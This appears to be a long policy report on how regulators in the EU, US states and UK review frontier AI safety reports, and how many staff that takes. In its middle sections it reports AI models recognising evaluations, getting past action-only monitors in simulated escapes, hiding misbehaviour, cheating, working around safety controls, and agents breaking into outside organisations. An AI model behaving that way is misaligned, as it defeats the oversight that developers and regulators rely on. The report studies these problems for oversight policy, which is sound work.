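By this stage the reviewer has a list of doubts, only some of which they can settle by reading. Two claims in the Mythos 5.1 card show the difference.

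Anthropic writes that it has raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. An official can check this at a desk, by comparing the card with the one for Mythos 5 and with the August risk report that Anthropic cites. The documents will show whether the rating changed and whether the company gives the same reason throughout. (They won't show that "low" is the right rating.)

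Anthropic also writes that its monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or long-term deception. It did find the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. To check these claims, an official would need the logs, the share of activity that Anthropic monitored and an estimate of how often the monitor misses bad behaviour. The percentage is hard to interpret without the total number of monitored completions. If there were 10 million, 0.01 percent would be 1,000 cases.

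A reviewing office can accept a report if the remaining doubts wouldn't change its view of the risk. It should send questions when the developer already has the missing information, such as the hours a red team worked or the number of completions monitored. A re-test makes sense when an important conclusion depends on the developer's judgement and the developer is unsure. For Mythos 5.1, the best candidates for a re-test are the CB-2 decision and the inconclusive manipulation test.

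The most damaging mistake at this last step is to accept a report because the deadline has come and nobody has found anything wrong. The office may have found nothing because it didn't have time to look.

### What developers disclose

Published reports omit much of the evidence a reviewer wants, and the rules often allow this. The EU's Code, as Martino Lena points out, specifies the stages at which providers must disclose information but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so a provider can comply while disclosing little.

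Martino Lena's more interesting complaint is that developers present choices about values as technical ones. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Whether that was acceptable depends on how much risk one is willing to take, which a better test would not settle. Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers make such choices, and to have every provider explain its decision at each point. Officials could then see which companies were outliers without searching a 200-page document for the choices, though they would still have to judge which choices were wrong.

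Outside evaluators who get more access may be able to publish less of what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR a large amount of internal information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

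Anthropic's reason is legitimate, and the American laws allow similar redactions for trade secrets. But an official with only the public version is often reviewing the weaker part of the case. For a substantive review, the office needs the full text and somewhere secure to keep it.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a complete and honest report is becoming weaker evidence, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

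This doesn't prove that the model behaved better than it would have in ordinary use, but testers can hardly find out whether it did. The obvious method is to compare the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. But if it suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, 500 runs would leave only 20 without suspicion. If the bad behaviour is rare, those 20 runs will probably contain none of it.

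Testers learn of these suspicions largely from the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and this evidence is becoming less reliable too. AISI found that models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the oversight of AI was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

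Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Developers use models to help build the tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the systems that evaluated them, which would give a misaligned model an opportunity for sabotage.

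These trends make a clean report harder to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to hide misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, since a company that notices and reports clumsy misconduct would probably notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might become more worried, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR concludes that evaluators cannot distinguish good behaviour from good concealment in a normal pre-release evaluation, and that they would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

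A government re-test has the same problem, since the 96 percent figure comes from a government test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that test awareness increasingly affects deception tests that rely only on a model's inputs and outputs, and that evaluators need access to the model's internal workings. Reviewers should therefore give less weight than they once did to a table of good alignment scores, and more to incident logs, unedited reasoning and analyses of the model's internals.

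### People, time and money

Published evaluations give some idea of how long a re-test takes. METR had 10 business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and another 10 to Opus 5.5, and covered one risk area each time. Its larger risk assessment exercises take longer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies provide free access and computing credits, so its evaluations don't show what a re-test would cost.

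AISI's output is the best public guide to a government body's review capacity. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, or roughly 15 a year. Some of these studies were probably much more thorough than others.

The time needed for a substantive review on paper can only be estimated. The estimate in the table is for specialists who already know the field, reviewing a report like the one for Mythos 5.1, which has about 94 pages on catastrophic risk.

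| Step | Who does it | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Legal or policy generalist | 0.5–1 |
| Comparison with the framework | Policy analyst with technical knowledge | 1–2 |
| Whether tests measure the risk | Biologist, security specialist, alignment researcher | 4–8 |
| Whether testers found the full ability | Machine-learning engineer | 3–6 |
| Red team's scope, time, access and independence | Security specialist | 2–4 |
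| Safeguards as deployed | Engineer or security specialist | 2–4 |
| Questions to the developer and decision | Lead reviewer with the specialists | 3–5 |
| Total | | about 15–30 |

Since several people can work at once, the review would take two to four weeks, including the wait for the developer's answers. At an assumed $1,000 to $1,500 per person-day, including overheads, it would cost between $15,000 and $45,000. Re-testing one risk area might occupy three to six people for four weeks, with half of that time spent preparing the tests and writing up the results. That comes to 60 to 120 person-days, or $60,000 to $180,000 excluding computing costs. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but re-testing even one risk area probably takes several times the work of reading the whole report.

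Dangerous tests take further work and time, because the office must keep them from harming anyone. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while several of its teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how they designed the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute was not ready to resume most of its testing until about the start of October.

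Developers don't wait for a review to finish before publishing their next report. Anthropic published system cards for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An office that took four weeks to review the first card would have received the second a week before it finished. It could reasonably save time by reading the second mainly for differences, but only if somebody had reviewed the first properly. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on its chemical and biological tests.

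## The staff and expertise that reviewing offices have

To keep up with reports at that pace, an office needs biologists, security specialists and machine-learning engineers as well as lawyers. It also needs a legal right to demand evidence and reliable access to the models, and no office yet is strong in all three. The EU has strong powers and about 40 people to use them. The UK has a much larger team of testers, but no law obliges developers to give them access. In the United States, a small federal centre tests the models that companies volunteer, while New York is still hiring staff to enforce its law.

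| | EU AI Office | US federal centre (CAISSI) | New York and California offices | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 | Sources conflict; the budget would pay for about 30 | New York still hiring; California uses existing agencies | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Staff for frontier models | About 40 | Unclear | Unclear | About 90 technical staff |
| Budget | €46.5 million (2025 figure) | $10 million a year | Developers pay in New York | Roughly $80 million a year |
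| Power over developers | Can demand evidence, order changes and impose fines | None | Can penalise or sue covered developers | None |
| Access to models | Compulsory since August 2026 | Voluntary, from five companies | Documents only | Voluntary |
| Record so far | Information requests to more than 30 companies | More than 40 evaluations; has stopped publishing | New York opened registration in November 2026 | More than 30 systems studied in two years |

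### The EU AI Office's headcount

Most of the AI Office's staff do not review models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page gives a total of more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, and lists six units. Four of the units work on subjects such as robotics, innovation policy, "societal good" and health. The other two, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", are the closest to the safety rules.

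Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament in a written reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI Safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This suggests that the unit is better prepared to judge claims about hacking than claims about biological weapons.

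Just before the office's enforcement powers began, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported a lower figure of 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The two figures are close and probably describe the same unit at different dates, or with different rules about whom to count. Thirty-six people is an average of nine for each of the four systemic risks named in the Guidance from the Commission to providers, which are biological attacks, loss of control, cyber offence and large-scale manipulation.

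The office is also due to gain 38 posts, but these are for other work. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the office's new duties would take 53 full-time staff. It expected to fill 15 of these posts internally and recruit for the other 38. Adding those 38 to the 40 in the safety unit would overstate how many people will review frontier models. Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*, described a recruitment drive in August for 40 contract agents, including technology specialists, legal officers and paralegals. The article appears to be machine-written and needs confirmation, but its figure is close enough to 38 that these may be largely the same posts.

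The Omnibus gives the AI Office substantial new duties. The office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, which would include a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. It also supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, and from 2028 it must set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out systems under official supervision. National authorities keep some cases, including systems used by border control authorities and financial institutions, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The EU's legislators agreed on the amendments on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved them on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

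Some of this work will come later, because the Omnibus also postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. The office may also learn something useful for model reviews by supervising the same companies' products. But in the short term the new duties compete with model reviews for the same lawyers, engineers and managers. Eleven days after the political agreement, five MEPs from several parties warned the Commission that the office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks.

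### Obstacles to hiring

The AI Office has taken a long time to reach its present size. In June 2024, the Commission announced that the Office would employ more than 140 people, according to Swipe Insight's *EU AI Office Structure Revealed* (2024). A year later, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* put the team at more than 100. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. Virkkunen's figure of just over 140 came several months after that deadline.

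Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. The office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax on them. That is good pay in most European professions, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The EU's pay scales are rigid, so managers have little room to offer more to a candidate they want.

Applicants also have to be citizens of an EU country, and there is political pressure to keep a balance among the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he doubted any formal rule required this balance. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that few AI experts have European citizenship. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay, or settle in cities such as London and Paris instead of Brussels. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the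 meantime.

The UK's AISI is a useful comparison for judging which of these obstacles matters most. It cannot match company salaries either, though it pays more than usual civil service rates. It can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs, and ministers set it up outside much of the normal bureaucracy. By August 2025 it had about 90 technical staff, and at least two members of the AI Office moved there that year. The comparison is imperfect because AISI started with more money, £100 million against the AI Office's €46.5 million, but it suggests that citizenship rules and slow procedures hinder EU hiring about as much as the gap with company pay does. The Commission could change its procedures more easily than it could match a frontier developer's offer.

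Senior posts stayed empty for a long time. In autumn 2025, the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Mätzler writes that the office has since appointed an adviser to support model testing and evaluation. The delay mattered because someone senior has to decide which tests count as good evidence, which new engineers cannot easily do among themselves.

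### What the EU office can demand

Legal powers make up for part of the shortage, because the office can require companies to do work that the office's staff would otherwise have to do. A reviewer can require a developer to say how many hours a red team worked, for example. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Act provides three powers, which the office is meant to use in order.

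The EU AI Office can require a provider to supply documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can evaluate a model under Article 92, but only if that information is insufficient or the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, has formally warned of systemic risk. The office may appoint experts from the panel to do the testing and may demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market under Article 93. If the provider offers commitments first, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

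Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers and for refusing access to a model, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. This helps a short-staffed office, because a company that answers carelessly in the hope that nobody will check risks a fine.

The scientific panel adds expertise without adding staff, but the office shares it with national authorities, which can also ask the panel for advice (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Christoph notes that few independent evaluators anywhere are qualified to assess frontier models, so the office, the panel and outside contractors all draw on much the same small pool.

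Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Next Web reported that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, instead. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA supports the Commission, so its results can help the AI Office assess hacking risks, but its expertise doesn't extend to biology or to whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

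### The first four months of EU enforcement

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the first information requests to 1 September rather than 24 August. The later date is probably that of wider press coverage, such as Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Virkkunen's account supports the earlier date. In an interview published on 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

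The figure of more than 30 companies refers to those that received questions about copyright. The office sent its questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen did not name them or say how many there were. She also told Euractiv that not every provider had received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. The 30-odd recipients may therefore exclude several of the largest developers, which makes the figure a less reliable guide to how many organisations the law covers.

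The safety questions covered evidence that published reports tend to leave out. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. A completeness check would not require these answers, so the office was evidently preparing for substantive review.

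Incidents then began to take up the office's time. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. Providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company would take. On 11 September he raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases.

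In October, the EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into outside organisations during the summer. One OpenAI case was the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's model had gained access to three organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November it had asked for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

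*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the office was still at the first of the three stages in its two most prominent cases.

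The Commission can start enforcing a new law quickly. It also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Christoph recalls that it opened its first cases under that law within months, imposed no fines in the first year and still persuaded platforms to take the rules seriously. But the officials who brought those cases had more colleagues and years of experience with competition law.

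The two AI cases also raise a legal question that more staff would not settle. The Act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during testing, so lawyers dispute whether it covers them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Act does not cover the incidents, the office could review a model's report at release but would have little authority over the period before it, when the summer's incidents happened.

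### Pour Demain's target of 160

In the best-known proposal for a larger EU team, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. It judged the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts later asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

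Pour Demain's 160 people would all supervise general-purpose models, which 36 to 40 people do now. This figure is separate from the total of about 160 people that the whole AI Office was supposed to reach by the end of 2025. To meet Pour Demain's figure, the Commission would have to add roughly 30 people a year to the supervision team until 2030. The entire office grew by about 40 people between mid-2025 and mid-2026, so at that rate about three-quarters of its growth would have to go into supervision every year, while the Omnibus duties also require staff.

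Christoph and AI Founders both report the recommendation without the workload behind it, such as the number of models a year or the days each one takes. Neither makes clear how the target should change if the Commission raised the threshold or many more developers passed it. The MEP Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 staff between them. He was counting two units and Pour Demain was counting one function, so the two proposals may be closer than they look. Both would make the present team several times larger.

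One proposal would have the extra staff verify what providers declare about themselves. In November 2026, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on these declarations. According to Uuk, the groups want the EU to be able to check details such as the compute a developer used and the results of its evaluations. Verifying compute would also help officials find developers that have passed the threshold without notifying anyone.

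### The federal centre in the United States

The US Commerce Department has an AI testing centre, but the federal government has no licensing or filing system for frontier models. The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes the administration's preferred term for AI.

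The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has access to models that other governments have had trouble obtaining. In the spring of 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let it test their models before release. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased systems. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards for tests in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. But the companies can withdraw at any time, and the centre can't delay a release or compel disclosure.

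The size of CAISI's staff is uncertain. The Next Web gives both "fewer than 200 staff" and "200-odd" in the same article. The Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) calls the centre "tiny" and puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI. A staff of 200 or more is implausible on that budget, which would leave at most $50,000 a person for salaries, computing and everything else. AISI had about 250 people and, by the same comparison, a budget of about $80 million, or $320,000 a person. At that rate, CAISI could pay for about 30 people. This is only a rough estimate, because staff lent or paid for by other agencies could raise the total.

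The centre has also lost two directors. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. Burns had given up valuable stock and moved across the country for the job. His removal could make hiring harder, because a government will often have to recruit people who understand frontier models from the companies that build them.

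By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed. The lack of published findings also affects California and New York, which receive documents from developers but have no testing programme of their own. Their officials could compare developers' claims with the federal results if the centre published them.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the damage from political interference would be hard to repair, because a reviewing office's conclusions are useful only to people who believe the office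 reached them itself. In September, Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration hasn't said how it will check that they do.

On 25 June, the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that amount insufficient. He proposed one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both. He conceded that nobody yet knew how much money the centre needed. At AISI's cost per person, $20 million would pay for about 60 people and $100 million for about 300.

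Congress must appropriate the authorised money separately, and the committee's account of the bill mentions no power to compel testing. A Senate bill goes further. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed on 24 September a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### State offices

In California, existing agencies do the work. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. If four to nine developers are covered and each files every three months, the office would receive 16 to 36 summaries a year, which one or two people could read. It is harder to find people in an emergency-management agency who can tell whether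 a developer's account of its own unreleased model is plausible, especially when the law tightly limits who else may see it. The attorney general, who can sue over false statements, faces the same shortage of technical knowledge at a later stage.

New York is building new teams. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, handles registration and incident reports and can impose penalties for some disclosure failures. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the unit will also help investigators elsewhere in James's office and draft policy proposals. The unit can seek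 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit, and was still hiring six weeks before the law was due to take effect. A lawyer is a sensible choice to lead a team that brings lawsuits, but if the unit suspected that a developer had described a weak test as strong evidence of safety, it would need an engineer or a biologist to explain to a court why this was misleading. Few such people work for state governments. The unit could hire them as expert witnesses for a single case, which costs less than keeping them on staff but only helps once somebody has noticed the problem.

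New York has one advantage over California because DIGIT and the ASSET Unit focus mainly on AI. Their staff will see filings from every covered developer and can learn what a normal filing looks like. In California, people with many other responsibilities would have to build up the same knowledge.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK has the opposite problem to the American states. AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, and describes its team as the largest in any government devoted to understanding AI capabilities and risks. It has more than twice as many technical staff as the EU's entire safety unit. It has recruited senior staff including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it was meant to work like a start-up inside government.

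No British law requires a frontier developer to file a safety framework or a model report, or to let AISI test anything. AISI needs the developer's consent, which can change from one release to the next. Anthropic, for instance, gave it early access to Mythos 5.2 but not to Mythos 5.1. A developer that expected an unflattering result could decline without breaking any rule.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has suggested that AISI's strength also comes partly from having no regulatory duties, which lets its staff concentrate on advanced models. In the EU, officials with similar skills have to draft guidelines, answer providers' questions and prepare cases that will stand up in court. A regulator with 90 technical staff would therefore do less testing than AISI, so AISI's record of about 15 systems a year is an optimistic guide to what a regulator of its size could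 manage.

### The case for a small team

Staffing may be adequate for now. When asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, Virkkunen gave her staffing figures and pointed to the safety unit's technical background, ENISA's support and the powers due in August. The number of covered developers is also small. If 12 to 28 organisations have models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026, a unit of 40 would have between one and three people for each. At 10^26, with perhaps five to ten covered developers, a state office could know every company well with far fewer staff.

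A small team can also choose its cases. Most of the large developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and the Commission has said that companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information. Officials can focus on the developers that worry them and rely on the threat of a fine of 3 percent of turnover to keep the others careful. Expertise matters more than headcount in this work, since one engineer who has run dangerous-capability tests may spot a flaw that ten generalists would miss. A large office hired in a hurry would have to lower its standards because there are so few qualified people.

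These are good arguments when applied to paper reviews of today's reports. Each report takes 15 to 30 person-days to review, so a unit of 40 specialists could read the main reports from every covered developer and still have time for other work. The arguments are less convincing for independent re-tests. Re-testing a single risk area takes several times as long as a paper review and needs people with the right specialism, so a cybersecurity expert with a free week cannot take over a biologist's evaluation.

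Experience since August also suggests that even familiar, cooperative companies can need substantial attention. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose voluntary disclosures the AI Office found insufficient, have both signed the Code and were in close contact with the Commission. Their cases have so far required at least two rounds of questions. The unit assessing the answers also has to review new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

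## Calculating how many reviewers are needed

A reviewing office can estimate its staffing from three numbers:

reviewers needed = reports per year × hours per report ÷ working hours per reviewer per year

Suppose an office receives 60 model reports a year and spends 1,000 hours on each. After leave, training and meetings, a full-time employee has perhaps 1,500 hours a year for reviews, so the office needs 60 × 1,000 ÷ 1,500 = 40 reviewers. A thousand hours is 125 eight-hour days, roughly enough for a paper review of the report (15 to 30 person-days) and a re-test of one risk area (60 to 120 person-days).

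Forty is also about the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit, which has duties besides reviews. If those duties took half of everyone's time, reviewing the same 60 reports would take 80 people.

Smaller filings add little to the total. In 2028, the 13 to 29 developers above 10^26 FLOP would file 65 to 145 frameworks and internal-use summaries under California's rules. If each takes 20 hours to review, they would need one or two reviewers.

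### Staffing at three thresholds

Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 34 in 2028, and 32 and 48 above 10^25. They published no forecast for 10^24, but in their central case each tenfold range of training compute contains about the same number of models. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 would therefore add about as many models as lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25, for a total of about 47 in 2026 and 62 in 2028.

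The table assumes 1,000 hours per report and 1,500 per reviewer. The last column uses Kumar and Manning's variant in which small models get a larger share of compute (*k* between 0.5 and 0.7). Each band then has about two and a half times as many models as the band above it.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Reviewers, 2026 | Reviewers, 2028 | Reviewers, 2028, with more small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 11 | 23 | 39 |
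| 10^25 | 21 | 32 | 107 |
| 10^24 | 31 | 41 | about 280 |

The two estimates for 10^24 in 2028 differ by a factor of almost seven, so an office could not plan its staffing at that threshold without a better count of small models. The higher estimate is probably more accurate because the forecasts miss many small models.

The hours spent on each report affect the number of reviewers needed even more than the number of models does. The next table uses the 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 and the midpoints of the earlier estimates of review time.

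| Depth of review | Hours per report | Reviewers for 48 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 8 | less than 1 |
| Paper review | 180 | 6 |
| Paper review and re-test of one risk area | 1,000 | 32 |
| Paper review and re-test of four risk areas | 3,060 | 98 |

The time needed per report varies by a factor of more than 30 between a quick paper review and a thorough re-test of all four EU risk areas. The number of new models in 2028 varies by a factor of four, from about 27 to 105, across Kumar and Manning's 90 percent intervals for the 10^25 threshold. Paper reviews of every model above 10^25 would take 6 people, while re-testing one risk area of every model above 10^26 would take 23. If a legislature lowers the threshold without specifying how deeply the office must review each report, most of the staffing need remains undetermined.

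By the same arithmetic, Pour Demain's target of 160 supervisory staff would allow about 3,300 hours for each of 48 reports, if two-thirds of the staff reviewed models and the rest did legal and administrative work. That is close to the time needed to re-test each model in all four risk areas.

### Why an office falls behind before it is full

The formula gives the minimum number of reviewers who could keep up if reports arrived at regular intervals and all took the same time to review. In practice, three reports arrive in some weeks and none in others, and reviewers can't save the idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one.

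In the simplest model of a queue, reports arrive at random, review times vary at random around an average, and one team reviews the reports in order. If *u* is the share of the team's capacity in use, the office holds an average of *u*/(1−*u*) reports, including the one under review. A new report has to wait for all of them, so the average wait before its review starts is *u*/(1−*u*) times the average review time. That is 4 times the average review time at 80 percent of capacity, 9 times at 90 percent and 19 times at 95 percent, and at 100 percent the backlog grows without limit.

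Suppose the 40 reviewers work in five teams of eight. Each team has 12,000 hours a year and finishes one 1,000-hour review a month, so 60 reports a year would use all their capacity and the backlog would keep growing. A sixth team would bring the office to 48 people and reduce the load to 83 percent. If each team dealt only with certain developers and so had its own queue, the average wait would still be five months. It would fall to about two and a half weeks if any team could take the next report from a shared queue. The wait in a real office would be somewhere in between, because the office may have only two biologists, and every report with a difficult biology section has to wait for them.

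Reports wait longer for review when releases are clustered. If reports arrived in threes instead of one at a time, the average wait for a team at 80 percent of capacity would rise from the time it takes to do 4 reviews to the time it takes to do 9, with the same number of reports over the year. Developers often release models within weeks of their rivals, and the EU's 2027 deadline for older models will produce another cluster.

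The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which checks the financial reports of listed companies, has a busy season each year because most companies end their financial year in December. Gunny and Hermis (2019), in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, studied 26,620 annual reports from 2005 to 2013. In the busy season, SEC staff were slightly less likely to send a company a comment letter setting out questions and objections, and they took longer to send one. The letters they did send were more likely to lead the company to correct its accounts. Gunny and Hermis conclude that staff concentrated on the worst cases. They found no sign that staff missed serious problems, but they could count only errors that came to light.

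The SEC's staff can prepare for a rush that comes every year. In *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020) found that when an unpredictable wave of share offerings and mergers reached the same staff, the quality of their letters on annual reports fell. AI developers choose their own release dates, so a reviewing office should expect unpredictable rushes more often than seasonal ones.

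Models may also be out of date before their review ends. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. An office with separate queues would need nine teams, or 72 people, for the average review to finish within ten weeks, including the wait. More than a third of its reviews would still take longer than that. Abandoning the review of a superseded model saves reviewers time, but then nobody has checked the report that the next report builds on. Abandoning a review also makes little sense if the model's weights can be downloaded, because people can go on using it for years.

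### Full reviews for a few reports

Triage reduces the number of reviewers needed more than any other change an office can make by itself. If the office gives 12 of the 60 reports the full 1,000 hours and the other 48 only 80 hours each, the total is 12,000 + 3,840 = 15,840 hours, which requires about 11 reviewers instead of 40. Those 11 would be working at 96 percent of capacity, and keeping them to about 80 percent would require 13.

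Eighty hours is ten person-days, less than a substantive paper review takes. It covers the completeness check, the comparison with the developer's framework and about a week of specialists' time on the claims that look weakest. Giving the 48 reports a substantive paper review of 180 hours each would raise the total from 11 reviewers to 14. Hiring those three people is probably the best use of money in the calculation, because without them four out of five reports would not get a substantive review.

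The short reviews also need reserved staff time. If they joined the same queue as the 1,000-hour reviews, a report that needed two weeks of attention could wait months. The short review is the office's main chance to notice that a report it passed over should have been among the 12.

### How the SEC chooses what to review

The SEC has practised triage for more than 40 years. Before 1980, its staff are believed to have examined nearly every filing, according to a memo by Beller (2002), then head of its Division of Corporation Finance. As the number of listed companies and share offerings grew, the division began selecting filings by risk. By 2001 it was reviewing 17 percent of annual reports, and more than half of listed companies had gone three years without a review, according to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Financial Oversight of Enron*.

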